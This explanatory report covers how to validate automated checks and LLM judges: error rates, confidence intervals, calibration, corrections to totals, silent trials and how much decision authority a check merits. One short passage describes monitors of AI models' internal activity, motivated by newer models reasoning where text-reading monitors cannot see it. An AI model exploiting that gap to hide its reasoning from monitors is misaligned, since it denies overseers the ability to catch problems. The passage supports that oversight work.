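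Pairs can also show which kinds of fault a check misses. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, built 500 pairs of clinical notes from doctors' consultations. In some pairs they removed a fact that the transcript established from one note, and in others they added or altered one. They then measured how often a judge scored the damaged note below the undamaged one, where 0.5 is chance. Eight judge designs achieved 0.79 to 0.94 on added or altered facts, but only 0.50 to 0.63 on omissions. Different wording, voting and automatic prompt optimisation did not make the judges usable for detecting omissions. A procedure that first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note did help. One version caught 36.9% of the notes with omissions at a false-alarm rate of 6.2%, an improvement that still missed most of them.

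A check that does well on pairs may still do poorly on single items. For example, it might give the sound report in one pair a suspicion score of 20 and its damaged twin 30, and in another pair give them 60 and 70. It ranks both pairs correctly, but no threshold separates the damaged reports from the sound ones, because the sound report at 60 scores higher than the damaged one at 30. The organisation receives reports without their twins, so it also needs the single-item rates.

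Showing the judge both versions together makes the task even easier. In the study by Liu and colleagues, when the judge scored the responses separately, it gave the good one a higher score in 63% of pairs and tied the two in 36%. When it compared them side by side, it picked the good one in 89% of pairs.

### How many labelled items are enough

A rate measured on 100 reports is only an estimate. The standard error of a share *p* in a sample of *n* is √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*), which for the 80% detection rate is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100) = 0.04. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from about 72% to 88%. The Wilson interval, which works better for small samples and for rates near 0 or 1, is 71% to 87% for detection and 9% to 23% for false alarms.

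The second interval has large consequences because it applies to 900 sound reports a month. At a false-alarm rate of 9%, the check raises about 84 false alarms a month, and at 23% about 210. If detection is exactly 80%, precision could be between 28% and 49%. Uncertainty about detection widens that range by only a few points. To narrow it, the staff should therefore label more sound reports rather than more flawed ones. With 400 labeled sound reports and the same observed false-alarm rate, the range would be about 32% to 43%.

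Very low false-alarm rates are hard to measure on small samples. The 1% for Qwen3-32B came from a single false alarm on 100 good responses, so the true rate could be as high as 5%. On all 403 scenarios, the false-alarm rate was 2.5% and the detection rate was 32%. With those figures, precision at a base rate of 10% drops from 76% to 59%. Detection rates are also imprecise when there are few bad items. In the English benchmark that Tang and Qu used, finding 9 of the 19 bad pairs would give a confidence interval of roughly 27% to 68%. Their preregistered comparison between the best model and a panel of three people was inconclusive because there were so few bad pairs.

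The base rate is also an estimate. If the staff got their 10% from finding ten flawed reports in a random sample of 100, the true share could be anywhere from 5.5% to 17%, and that uncertainty alone means precision could be anywhere from 24% to 53%. A more direct method is to run the check on ordinary reports and have experts review a random sample of 100 flags. If 37 are right, the interval for precision is 28% to 47%. This method doesn't require an estimate of the base rate, but it finds none of the flaws that the check missed.

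### Choosing and dividing the labelled items

A random sample of 200 reports would contain about 20 flawed ones. If the check caught 16 of them, the interval for the detection rate would run from 58% to 92%, which is too wide to be very useful, so the staff oversampled flawed reports. Oversampling doesn't bias the two error rates as long as the reports in each group are typical of it, because each rate describes only one group.

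That condition is easy to break. If the staff find flawed reports by looking only through reports the check flagged, the check will appear to catch 100% of them. If they fill the sound half with unusually clear, well-written reports, the measured false-alarm rate will be too low. Faults that readers complained about are probably more obvious than average. A sensible compromise is to collect flawed reports in several ways, record how each one was found, and compare the detection rates. If the check catches 90% of the reports that drew complaints and 50% of those found by random reading, the second figure is the better guide, even though it rests on fewer reports.

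The labelled reports then need to go into three separate groups:

- Examples for the prompt, which show the judge what passes and what fails.
- Development items, on which the staff compare prompts, models and thresholds.
- A test set, which they use once, after all those choices are final.

If a judge's prompt includes a report and its verdict, the judge will probably get that report right, so including it in the test would inflate the score. Choosing a prompt by its test score also inflates that score, though less obviously. Suppose the staff try 20 equally good prompts, each with a true accuracy of 82.5% on a balanced set of 200 reports. Each prompt should get about 165 right, give or take five. If their errors are independent, the staff will pick the luckiest prompt, which will get about 175 right, or 87.5%. In practice, similar prompts make similar errors, so the bias is usually smaller,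 but it is always upward. Choosing a threshold has the same effect, and Collot and colleagues likewise recommend separate labelled data for it.

Related items should stay in the same group. Fox and colleagues divided their notes by consultation, so that no consultation used to improve a prompt could reappear in the test. They fixed a test set of 151 pairs from 47 consultations before optimisation began. The organisation could keep all reports by the same authors together. Otherwise staff may tune the check to one laboratory's habits and then test it on more reports from that laboratory.

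Using the test set only once takes some discipline, because a disappointing result makes people want to read the errors, fix the prompt and try again. They can do that, but those reports then become development items, and the next test needs new ones.

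## What "calibrated" means, and correcting for a check's known errors

When someone calls a check "calibrated", they may mean any of three things:

1. People adjusted its instructions until its verdicts agreed with theirs often enough.
2. The probabilities it gives match how often reports turn out to be flawed.
3. People know its error rates well enough to correct totals based on its verdicts.

The first use is loose. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), experts scored 15 of 54 code-quality cases, and "a model calibrated against those humans" labelled the other 39. The phrase describes how the developers set up the model but doesn't give its error rate. The second is the usual meaning in statistics and the one used here. The third comes from work on correcting biased totals, where researchers often call the labelled items a calibration set.

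### Calibration without discrimination, and the reverse

A check is calibrated if the probabilities it gives match how often reports are actually flawed. For example, about 30% of the reports it gives a 30% chance of being flawed should be flawed. Calibration doesn't require any discrimination, which is the ability to tell flawed reports from sound ones, and even perfect discrimination doesn't guarantee calibration.

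Suppose 10% of reports are flawed, and a check gives every report a 10% chance of being flawed. The check is perfectly calibrated, but it can't separate flawed reports from sound ones, because any threshold will flag either every report or none.

A second check gives every flawed report a 4% chance of being flawed and every sound report a 2% chance. It ranks every flawed report above every sound one, so the area under its ROC curve is 1. But its probabilities are badly wrong, since all the reports at 4% are flawed and none of those at 2% are.

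The staff can use some labelled reports to correct the second check, replacing 4% with 100% and 2% with 0%. Replacing numbers can't help the first check, because it gives every report the same number, whether the report is flawed or sound.

The Brier score is a common summary of how good a set of probabilities is. It is the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where a flawed report counts as 1 and a sound one as 0, so lower is better:

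- First check: 0.1 × (0.10 − 1)² + 0.9 × (0.10 − 0)² = 0.090
- Second check: 0.1 × (0.04 − 1)² + 0.9 × (0.02 − 0)² ≈ 0.093

The useless check gets the slightly better Brier score. The score depends on both calibration and discrimination, so a poor score doesn't show which of the two is poor.

A reliability diagram isolates calibration. It groups items by the probability they received and plots the average probability in each group against the observed frequency. The points for a calibrated check lie on the diagonal. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) gives the numbers for a judge that stated how likely answer A was to beat answer B in 490 pairs:

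| Stated probability that A wins | Average in the group | How often A won |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 20% | 17% | 12% |
| 20 to 40% | 29% | 41% |
| 40 to 60% | 43% | 53% |
| 60 to 80% | 69% | 46% |
| 80 to 100% | 88% | 76% |

The judge was somewhat overconfident in the top group. It did worse in the group below, where it favoured A but A lost more often than it won. The probabilities that the model internally assigned to each possible answer were further off, by an average of 27 points per group compared with 12 for the stated ones. Internal probabilities can still be good for ranking items, but people shouldn't read them as frequencies without testing them.

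Measuring a model's accuracy does not show whether it is calibrated. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) asked models for the probability that their own answers were right. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was the most accurate, but Claude Opus 4.6 had the best Brier score.

Some errors in a model's probabilities are easier to correct than others. Temperature scaling makes all the probabilities more or less extreme by adjusting a single number. This was enough to make a small trained classifier almost perfectly calibrated in *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026), but it barely helped the models that classified conflict events in Nigeria and Cameroon in *Are LLMs Ready for Conflict Monitoring?* (2026). Isotonic regression, which uses observed frequencies to fit a new probability to each score without reversing the order of the scores, worked much better for those models. It cut the Brier score by 17% on the Nigerian data and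 28% on the Cameroonian data.

### Correcting the share of flagged reports

Many checks give only a verdict, so there are no probabilities to calibrate. People may still want to use the verdicts to estimate what share of reports is flawed. The share that the check flags is a misleading estimate, because it flags 21.5% of reports when only 10% are flawed. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen described the same problem in medical screening in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978) and gave a correction.

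If *b* is the true share of flawed reports, the flags come from two groups:

flagged share = detection rate × *b* + false-alarm rate × (1 − *b*)

Solving for *b* gives the Rogan-Gladen correction:

*b* = (flagged share − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

In the running example, this is (0.215 − 0.15) / (0.80 − 0.15) = 0.10, which is the true share of flawed reports. Counting reports gives the same result. If all 1,000 reports were sound, the check would flag 150 of them. It flagged 215, 65 more. Each flawed report that replaces a sound one adds 0.65 flags on average, so there must be 65 / 0.65 = 100 flawed reports.

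*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) works out the direction of the error in the uncorrected share. Applied to flawed reports, the result is that the flagged share is too high when false alarms outnumber missed flaws, and too low when the reverse is true. For this check, the two balance when 0.15 / (0.15 + 0.20), or 43%, of reports are flawed, so the flagged share is too high below that level and too low above it.

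The correction can produce impossible answers. If the check flagged 120 of 1,000 reports, the estimate would be (0.12 − 0.15) / 0.65, or −4.6%. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues explain in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* that such a result means the assumed error rates are inconsistent with the observed share. This may happen by chance or because the error rates come from a population that is too different. The formula also fails when the detection rate equals the false-alarm rate, because the flagged share is then the same however many reports are flawed. This is the case for a check that never flags anything. As *Catching One in Five* (2026) points out, a reading of 0% from such a check is no evidence about the true rate unless people label some items themselves.

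### How uncertain the corrected share is

The corrected share of 10% assumes that the staff know the check's error rates exactly, but they only have estimates from 100 flawed and 100 sound reports. Uncertainty about the false-alarm rate affects the result much more than uncertainty about the detection rate. Across the 95% interval for the detection rate (71% to 87%), the corrected share falls from 11.6% to 9.0%. Across the 95% interval for the false-alarm rate (9% to 23%), it falls from 17.6% to below zero.

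Lee and colleagues combine these sources of uncertainty in one formula, which builds on earlier work in epidemiology. Let *s* be the flagged share among *n* reports, *d* the detection rate measured on *m*₁ flawed reports, and *f* the false-alarm rate measured on *m*₀ sound ones. Then:

variance = [*s*(1 − *s*)/*n* + (1 − *b*)² × *f*(1 − *f*)/*m*₀ + *b*² × *d*(1 − *d*)/*m*₁] / (*d* − *f*)²

In the running example, the variance is (0.00017 + 0.00103 + 0.00002) / 0.4225 ≈ 0.0029, so the standard error is 0.054 and the 95% margin is 10.5 percentage points. Lee and colleagues also adjust the interval for small samples, which here gives about 0% to 19%. After labelling 200 reports, the staff can't rule out that almost no reports are flawed or that nearly a fifth are.

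About 85% of the variance comes from the false-alarm rate. Because there are 900 sound reports, an error of one percentage point in that rate changes the expected number of flags by nine. The same error in the detection rate changes it by one. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) also concludes that false alarms cause most of the bias when violations are rare. Running the check on more reports barely narrows the margin, which would still be 9.8 points with unlimited verdicts.

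Suppose instead that the staff ignore the check, draw 200 reports at random, and have experts label them. If 20 are flawed, the estimate is again 10%, and the margin is 1.96 × √(0.1 × 0.9 / 200), or 4.2 points. That is less than half the margin obtained with the check, for the same number of labels. The comparison also understates the labeling the check requires, because at a base rate of 10% the staff would have to read about 1,000 random reports to find 100 flawed ones.

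Edwards and colleagues give a medical example of the same difficulty. In a survey in East Africa, 12 of 225 pregnant women (5.3%) tested positive on a rapid HIV test. In the validation study, the test detected 208 of 221 infected women and gave a false positive for one of only 32 uninfected women. Correcting for these error rates gives a prevalence of 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. Most of that uncertainty comes from the false-positive rate, which is based on a single positive result.

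Dividing the labels better between flawed and sound reports narrows the margin somewhat. Lee and colleagues first label a small pilot set, such as ten reports of each kind, to estimate the error rates roughly. They then use those rates and the flagged share to decide how many more of each kind to label. With the example's rates, their rule assigns about 150 of the 200 labels to sound reports, which reduces the margin from 10.5 to 9.0 points. The rule is an approximation for checks that make few errors. Minimising the exact formula assigns about 180 labels to sound reports and gives a margin of 8.6 points, still twice that of the random sample.

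The check has to be much better before this correction beats human labels alone. Lee and colleagues consider a check that is equally accurate on flawed and sound items. When half of the items are flawed, it needs a detection rate above about 85% and a false-alarm rate below 15%. When 10% are flawed, their formula requires about 93% and 7%. None of the judges they tested on Chatbot Arena data was good enough, although the stronger ones came closer.

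In simulations, Lee and colleagues' intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time, while intervals based on the raw share almost never did. Even when their intervals are wide, they are better than narrow ones around the wrong number. But if the staff can label a random sample, they have better ways to use the check.

### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) corrects the flagged share without estimating the detection and false-alarm rates separately. The staff have experts label a random sample of reports and run the check on the same reports. The flagged share minus the flawed share in this sample estimates how much the check overcounts, and the staff subtract that estimate from the flagged share among all reports. If experts call 20 of 200 reports flawed and the check flags 43, it overcounts by 11.5 percentage points. Subtracting this from the 21.5%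 flagged among all reports gives 10%.

This version can also be worse than ignoring the check, because it relies on the verdicts equally whether they are good or bad. A tuned version, PPI++, avoids this by starting from the experts' count. Suppose the check flags 50 of the 200 labelled reports, or 25%, compared with 21.5% of all reports. The sample probably has slightly too many flawed reports as well, so PPI++ lowers the experts' estimate by a fraction of the 3.5-point difference. The fraction that minimises the variance here is 0.29, so the estimate falls by one point. If the check is useless, the best fraction is zero and the experts' estimate doesn't change.

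In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove that in large random samples, plain PPI has a smaller variance than Rogan-Gladen unless the judge is perfect. They also prove that for pass/fail verdicts no method does better than tuned PPI under the same assumptions. The next table shows the results of applying the published formulas to 200 labelled reports and another 1,000 that only the check has evaluated. It also includes a much better check, which detects 95% of flawed reports and falsely flags 1% of sound ones.

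| Method | 95% margin, check in the example | 95% margin, better check |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 4.2 points | 4.2 points |
| Rogan-Gladen, 100 flawed and 100 sound | 10.5 points | 2.8 points |
| Rogan-Gladen, random sample | 8.6 points | 2.6 points |
| Plain PPI, random sample | 5.8 points | 2.5 points |
| Tuned PPI, random sample | 3.7 points | 2.2 points |

With the check in the example, only tuned PPI improves on human labels alone. It improves by half a point, about as much as adding 46 labels would. With the better check, every method improves on human labels alone, and tuned PPI with the 200 labels is about as precise as 690 labels without the check.

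The ranking is the same on real data. Chen and colleagues estimated how often people on Chatbot Arena preferred one model to another, using labels for 10% of about 400 to 500 comparisons and an LLM judge for the rest. The 90% intervals from Rogan-Gladen averaged 76 to 96 points wide, which makes them almost useless for a percentage that must fall between 0 and 100. The intervals from tuned PPI were 27 to 30 points wide.

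Correction also has a theoretical limit. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) shows that if a judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no correction can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half. The savings the paper found in practice were even smaller. People evaluating the newest models will often be in this position, since they may have no better model to use as the judge.

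The staff can get a little more from the check in the example by using it to choose which reports the experts read. They could label about 90 random flagged reports and 110 random passed ones, then weight the two results by 21.5% and 78.5%. This gives a margin of about 3.3 points for the same 200 labels, because flagged reports are much more likely to be flawed, so labelling them is more informative. It also directly estimates the precision of the flags.

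### When the labelled reports come from elsewhere

PPI needs labelled reports that are representative of the reports it is used on. If the staff used the original validation set, in which half of the reports are flawed, PPI would give the wrong answer. The check flagged 47.5% of that set, so it would seem to undercount by 2.5 points, and PPI would raise the estimate from 21.5% to 24%. Rogan-Gladen gives 10% from the same labels. Lee and colleagues prefer that method because it remains valid when the share of flawed items changes, as long as the check's two error rates stay the same.

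That condition often fails. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, used LLM judges to compare how well two language models answered biology questions. Gemma 3 was right 4.8 points more often than Qwen 2.5, but one judge's raw verdicts put Gemma 3 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates widened the estimated deficit to 33 points, with an interval that excluded zero. The judge could barely distinguish Gemma 3's right answers from its wrong ones (Youden's *J* was 0.09) but did better on Qwen 2.5 (0.38). The correction divides by *J*, so a low *J* magnifies any mismatch in the error rates. Tuned PPI, with labels for each model's own answers, correctly put Gemma 3 ahead but overestimated its lead at 14.9 points.

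*Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) found the same problem when comparing successive versions of AI coding agents. Using the judges' raw verdicts, estimates of the difference between two versions were off by 3.8 points on average. When Li corrected the newer version's score with error rates measured on the older one, the average error rose to 19.5 points, and the correction increased the error in 59 of 60 comparisons. The error rates varied widely, with GPT-6 Sol catching between 31% and 98% of the failed patches, depending on the agent.

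Labelling both versions' current output avoided this bias, but the judges then saved little work. With 80 labelled tasks, test results alone gave intervals 14.9 points wide. Plain PPI widened them to 19.8 points, and tuned PPI narrowed them to 14.2. With 20 labelled tasks, the tuned intervals were slightly too narrow and contained the right value 89.5% of the time instead of 95%.

The organisation's best choice is usually tuned PPI with a random sample of the reports whose flawed share it wants to know. Rogan-Gladen makes sense when the only labels available come from a set with a different mix of flawed and sound reports, and there is good reason to think the check makes errors at the same rates on both sets. If those rates depend on a visible feature such as report length, Lee and colleagues suggest estimating them separately for short and long reports, correcting each group, and then averaging.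 Fiedler recommends measuring *J* separately for each model under comparison. If the values clearly differ, the same error rates can't be used for both models. Similar values are reassuring but don't prove that the same rates apply, and when the models are nearly tied, even a small mismatch can make the worse one appear better.

### A corrected total does not correct any verdict

All of these corrections apply to a total, and they leave each verdict as likely to be wrong as it was before. Even when the staff know that 10% of reports are flawed, they don't know which 80 of the 215 flagged reports are flawed, or which 20 of the 785 passed reports the check should have flagged.

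For example, suppose a much worse check detects 60% of flawed reports and falsely flags 40% of sound ones. It flags 420 of the 1,000 reports, and the correction gives (0.42 − 0.40) / (0.60 − 0.40) = 0.10. If the staff knew both error rates exactly, they could use this check to estimate the flawed share over several years fairly accurately. But only 60 of its 420 flags, or 14%, would be correct. If the staff sent back every flagged report, they would return 360 sound reports a month.

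Calibrated probabilities are more useful for individual reports because, if the check also discriminates, they separate reports that are probably flawed from those that probably aren't. Staff can use them to decide which cases to hand to a person. Even so, a probability of 37% means that 37 in 100 similar reports are flawed. If the organisation automatically returns all 100, it also returns 63 sound reports, however well calibrated the check is.

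## Levels of decision authority and the evidence each requires

A check's error rates don't settle what its verdicts may do, because each level of authority makes different people pay for a mistake. From least to most authority, the main levels are these:

| Level | Who suffers from a false alarm | Who suffers from a missed flaw | What has to be good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent running: the people who decide can't see the verdicts | Nobody | Nobody | Nothing yet, since the aim is to measure |
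| Advice: an editor sees the verdict and decides | The editor, who loses time, and perhaps the author | Readers, if a pass makes the editor less careful | Precision of flags |
| Ordering the queue: editors read flagged reports first | Authors of reports further back, who wait longer | Readers, if nobody gets to the report | Ranking of flawed reports above sound ones |
| Deciding only confident cases | The author | Readers | Error rate among the decided cases |
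| Clearing only: unflagged reports go out unread | The editor, who loses time | Readers | Share of flawed reports among those cleared |
| Rejecting only: flagged reports go back unread | The author | The editor, who has to find the flaw unaided | Precision of flags |
| Deciding every case, with appeal | The author, who must appeal or give up | Readers | Both of the last two, and a reliable appeal process |

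### Silent running

Silent running means running a check on real cases while hiding its verdicts from the editors who decide them. The editors work as before, so the check's errors do no harm. If the editors read every report, the staff can also use their decisions as labels that the check cannot have influenced.

A silent run can reveal that a check fails on live inputs after passing validation. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that used ultrasound images to predict which infants with a swollen kidney had an obstruction that would need surgery. On held-back images from the original data, the area under its ROC curve was 0.90. From August to December 2020, a research team recorded the model's predictions for new patients while clinicians treated those patients as usual, without seeing the predictions. The area fell to 0.50, no better than guessing,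 and the model classified all 523 kidneys as obstructed.

The main cause was the file format. The model had been trained on JPEG files, and the new images were PNGs. Converting them to JPEG raised the area to 0.85. The new patients were also younger, and their obstructions were more often on the right, but adjusting the model for age and side barely helped.

That figure came from the same kidneys that had exposed the fault, so the team retrained the model and ran a second silent trial on 711 other kidneys. The area under the curve was 0.91, the detection rate 97% and the false-alarm rate 46%. Since about 11% of these kidneys were obstructed, only about one flag in five would have been correct. A doctor who wants to miss very few obstructions could use such a model as advice, but its flags alone would not justify surgery.

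A silent run also shows how much work the flags would create. *Accelerating health system innovation* describes practice at the Duke Institute for Health Innovation, where staff examine measures including alerts per shift and the consequences of each false positive and false negative before a model enters silent mode. For the research reports, the workload would be 215 flags a month, or about ten per working day.

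Silent runs are easiest when the true outcome becomes known without extra work. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes how researchers at Great Ormond Street Hospital in London stored length-of-stay predictions for 1,052 admissions over six months, then compared them with the actual stays. Often someone has to establish the correct answer, and many studies do this poorly. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* covers 75 silent evaluations published between 2015 and 2025. Nearly all reported measures such as the area under the curve, but far fewer described checking the outputs against the clinical facts on site. There are no formal guidelines for silent trials, but Melissa McCradden, who also worked on the kidney study, leads a project to write some. She would like silent trials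 to become mandatory in medicine, according to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine*.

LLM judges in healthcare have mostly not reached this stage. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) reviewed 134 studies in *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* and found that most of the evidence came from archived cases and benchmarks. They propose silent running as an intermediate step. Because clinicians never see the judge's verdicts during silent running, it can't show how they would react to them. A judge that will influence treatment may therefore also need a trial in actual use.

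### Advice and the order of the queue

At the next level, an editor sees the flags and decides. With a precision of 37%, the editor opens 215 flagged reports to find 80 flaws. (Whether advice is as harmless as it looks is a separate question.)

Essay scoring has a long history of a particularly cautious kind of advice, in which a machine score serves as a check on a human one. If the two are close, the human score stands. If they differ by more than a set amount, a second person reads the essay. Williamson, Xi and Breyer (2012), in *A Framework for Evaluation and Use of Automated Scoring*, gave numerical conditions for using such programs in high-stakes tests:

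- Weighted kappa and correlation with human scores are both at least 0.70.
- Agreement with a human is at most 0.10 lower than agreement between two humans.
- The average machine score is within 0.15 standard deviations of the average human score.

A correlation of 0.70 means the machine scores account for about half of the variance in the human scores. The second condition is probably the most useful, because it allows for how hard the essays are to score. The first condition would transfer badly to rare flaws, because kappa falls as flaws get rarer.

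The organisation could copy the arrangement by asking for a second reading whenever the check disagrees with the editor. If the editor were always right, all 155 of these readings each month would be wasted, 135 on false alarms and 20 on missed flaws. The extra readings make sense only if second readers would find enough mistakes by editors.

Editors can also use a check to choose which reports to read first. If they eventually read every report, the check's errors only cause delays. But suppose they have time for only 215 of 1,000 reports a month. Reading the flagged ones first finds 80 flawed reports, compared with about 22 in random order. If the other 785 then go out unread, the check has in effect cleared them, even though nobody meant to give it that authority. Li and colleagues consider this kind of triage, such as picking out doubtful clinical documents for a clinician to review,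 more feasible as an early use than autonomous evaluation. They also warn that favourable verdicts can create false reassurance.

AI companies use some checks as an additional alarm behind other safeguards. According to Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, Anthropic wants monitors that inspect a model's internal activity because newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so a monitor that reads only their text may miss problems. Anthropic already runs production monitors based on tools that translate internal activity into text, but these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. For a backup like this, the detection rate on problems that the other safeguards miss matters more than the overall detection rate.

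### Deciding only the confident cases

Most checks are right more often on some reports than on others. If the staff can tell which ones, the check can decide those and pass on the rest. The hard part is choosing the threshold, because a model that claims 90% confidence may be right much less often. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, choose it from labelled examples so that the error rate among the decided cases stays under a set limit:

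1. Set the limit, such as 10%, and how sure you want to be of meeting it, such as 90%.
2. Start with a very high threshold. Count the labelled items above it (*n*) and the judge's errors among them (*k*).
3. Find the upper bound *U*, the error rate at which *k* or fewer errors in *n* items would happen only 10% of the time.
4. If *U* is within the limit, lower the threshold and repeat. Stop at the first failure and use the last threshold that passed.

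In this invented example, the limit is 10%:

| Confidence threshold | Reports above it | Errors | Observed error rate | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 60 | 1 | 1.7% | 6.3% |
| 0.90 | 100 | 4 | 4.0% | 7.8% |
| 0.85 | 140 | 10 | 7.1% | 10.8% |

The observed error rate at 0.85 looks acceptable, but the true rate could be above 10%, so the staff choose 0.90.

That margin makes a big difference. Jung and colleagues had language models pick the better of two summaries, aiming for 90% agreement with the human majority. A cheap model judged first and passed the pairs it was unsure about to stronger models. With thresholds chosen on 500 labelled pairs, the system decided 55.7% of pairs and met the target in 90.8% of 1,000 random splits of the data. GPT-4 alone, deciding whenever its own confidence reached 90%, met the target in only 42.0% of splits. When GPT-4's threshold was chosen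 by the observed error rate, without a margin, it met the target in 47.5% of splits and decided 57.7% of pairs, only slightly more than the safer method. These models are long out of date, but the procedure works with any judge.

The share of cases a judge can decide depends on how well its confidence predicts its errors. Jung and colleagues ran the judge several times on each pair of answers, each time with example judgements from a different person, and used the agreement between runs as its confidence. On one set of chatbot answers, this method reduced the average gap between GPT-4's confidence and its accuracy from 22 percentage points to under 10.

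When flaws are rare, a judge that confidently passes everything can meet a single limit on errors, so the organisation needs separate limits for confident flags and confident passes. Checking the limit on passes can take a lot of labelling. To show with 90% confidence that fewer than 1% of confident passes are flawed, the staff need to label at least 230 of them and find no flaws.

The labelled reports also have to be a random sample of those the judge will decide, so the validation set, in which 50% of the reports are flawed, can't be used. Jung and colleagues tested one departure from this rule. They chose thresholds on answers from some chatbots, applied them to answers from others, and still met their targets more than 90% of the time. This is encouraging, but *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* compared AI coding agents and showed that a judge's detection rate can vary greatly depending on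 whose work it evaluates.

The cases left for people tend to be hard for them too. On the pairs the system declined to judge, an average of 82% of human raters sided with the majority, compared with 90% on the pairs it decided. Passing a case to a person therefore doesn't guarantee a correct answer.

### Deferring when the evidence is missing

An automated judge can give a confident verdict without any basis for it. If a report omits how the researchers chose their participants, the right response may be to ask the author instead of giving a verdict. Alsayed (2026), in *When AI Should Not Decide*, built an option to defer into a system that assesses answers to job interview questions. For each of three criteria, a language model judges whether the answer shows the skill, shows bad practice, or leaves the matter open, and quotes the words it relied on. Code then checks that the quotation appears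 in the answer. The system returns "do not advance" if bad practice is confirmed on any criterion, returns "advance" if the skill is confirmed on all three, and otherwise defers.

A further rule tests stability. Each answer exists in three wordings, and when an annotator considers them equivalent, all three must get the same decision or the system defers all three. On 216 test answers, the methods compared as follows:

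| Method | Answers decided | Decisions that disagree with the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical scores, deferring those in the middle | 71% | 3 of 154 (1.9%) |
| Evidence categories | 93% | 9 of 200 (4.5%) |
| Evidence categories and quotation check | 90% | 8 of 195 (4.1%) |
| All of these, with the stability rule | 85% | 7 of 184 (3.8%) |

The stability rule lowered the disagreement rate by deferring 11 more answers, but ten of those had agreed with the reference. People would have had to read all 11 to avoid one disagreement. The ten came from groups in which the system advanced two wordings and deferred the third. In an earlier round with another 216 answers, the rule deferred 26 more and avoided 11 disagreements, or one for every 2.4 answers read. Anyone adding a rule for abstaining should work out how many answers people must read to avoid one disagreement, because almost any rule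 can lower the error rate by deciding fewer cases.

The study says little about hiring itself. A language model wrote the answers, and the reference decisions came mostly from AI-assisted annotation.

### Deciding one way only

An organisation can let a check clear reports but not reject them, or the reverse. Which of these a check deserves depends on what each error costs. Let *R* be the cost of reading a report, *M* the cost of publishing a flawed one, and *F* the cost of rejecting a sound one. Assume for simplicity that people judge correctly whenever they read a report. The monthly costs are then:

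| | Reject all unread | Publish all unread | Read all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 215 flagged reports (80 flawed, 135 sound) | 135*F* | 80*M* | 215*R* |
| 785 unflagged reports (20 flawed, 765 sound) | 765*F* | 20*M* | 785*R* |

Automatically rejecting the flagged reports is better than publishing them all only if passing a flawed report does at least 135/80, or about 1.7, times as much harm as rejecting a sound one. If someone is available to read the flagged reports, automatic rejection also has to be better than reading them. It is better only if the harm of rejecting a sound report is less than the effort of 215/135, or about 1.6, readings, which is a strict condition if rejection does the author any real harm.

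Automatic clearing of the unflagged reports pays only if a missed flaw costs less than 785/20, or about 39 readings.

The same check can merit the authority to clear reports but not to reject them, or the reverse. Suppose reading a report takes an hour, a missed flaw does as much harm as losing 30 hours of work, and a wrong rejection does as much as losing 10. Automatically clearing the unflagged reports then loses the equivalent of 600 hours, while reading them takes 785, so the check should have that authority. Automatically rejecting the flagged reports loses the equivalent of 1,350 hours, while reading them takes 215, so the check should not have that authority. If a missed flaw instead does as much harm as losing 100 hours, but a wrongly rejected author can resubmit with an hour's work, both conclusions are reversed. Automatic rejection then loses 135 hours, less than the 215 needed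 to read the flagged reports, and automatic clearing loses the equivalent of 2,000, more than the 785 needed to read the unflagged ones.

The limits depend on the base rate. If only 1% of reports were flawed, clearing reports would be worthwhile as long as missing a flaw was less bad than having to do about 420 readings. Rejecting reports would be worthwhile only if missing a flaw was at least 19 times as bad as a wrong rejection. The limits also depend on the measured error rates, which are uncertain. At the original base rate, the 95% interval for the detection rate, 71% to 87%, puts the limit for clearing between about 27 and 59 readings, so a cautious organisation would use 27.

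Human error, by contrast, raises the limit for clearing. If editors overlook half of the flaws in unflagged reports, reading all 785 catches only ten, and the limit doubles to about 78 readings.

Garg, Hager and colleagues (2026), in *RuleForge*, describe a system at Amazon Web Services whose automated checks may reject but not accept. A language model writes rules for spotting web requests that exploit known software vulnerabilities. Each rule has to get through a series of gates:

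1. The rule must correctly classify at least eight of ten invented requests, seven of them malicious and three harmless.
2. An LLM judge rejects the rule if it sees more than a 50% chance that the rule misses attacks, or more than a 30% chance that it targets something merely correlated with the vulnerability.
3. The system tries the rule on real web traffic where possible. More than 70% of the internet addresses it matches must have a record of malicious activity.
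4. A security engineer reviews the rule and makes the final decision.

The judge separates good rules from bad ones only fairly well, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.75 on 100 rules when the traffic test is the reference. This is enough for its limited authority because a wrong rejection does little harm. The system writes five candidate rules for each vulnerability and can revise each one up to five times, using the judge's explanation of what was wrong. In a trial on 50 vulnerabilities, adding the judge and its feedback reduced the number of bad rules that got through by 67%, with no loss of good ones. The trial doesn't show how much of this benefit came from the rejections and how much from the explanations.

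Accepting a bad rule is much more serious, because the rule could mark ordinary users as attackers. When Garg and colleagues compared the judge's reasoning with an expert's on nine rules, the judge was overconfident about three and missed limitations that the expert had seen. It makes sense that an engineer still reviews every rule that passes the other gates. The company has limited how many vulnerabilities the system processes so that it doesn't overwhelm these reviewers.

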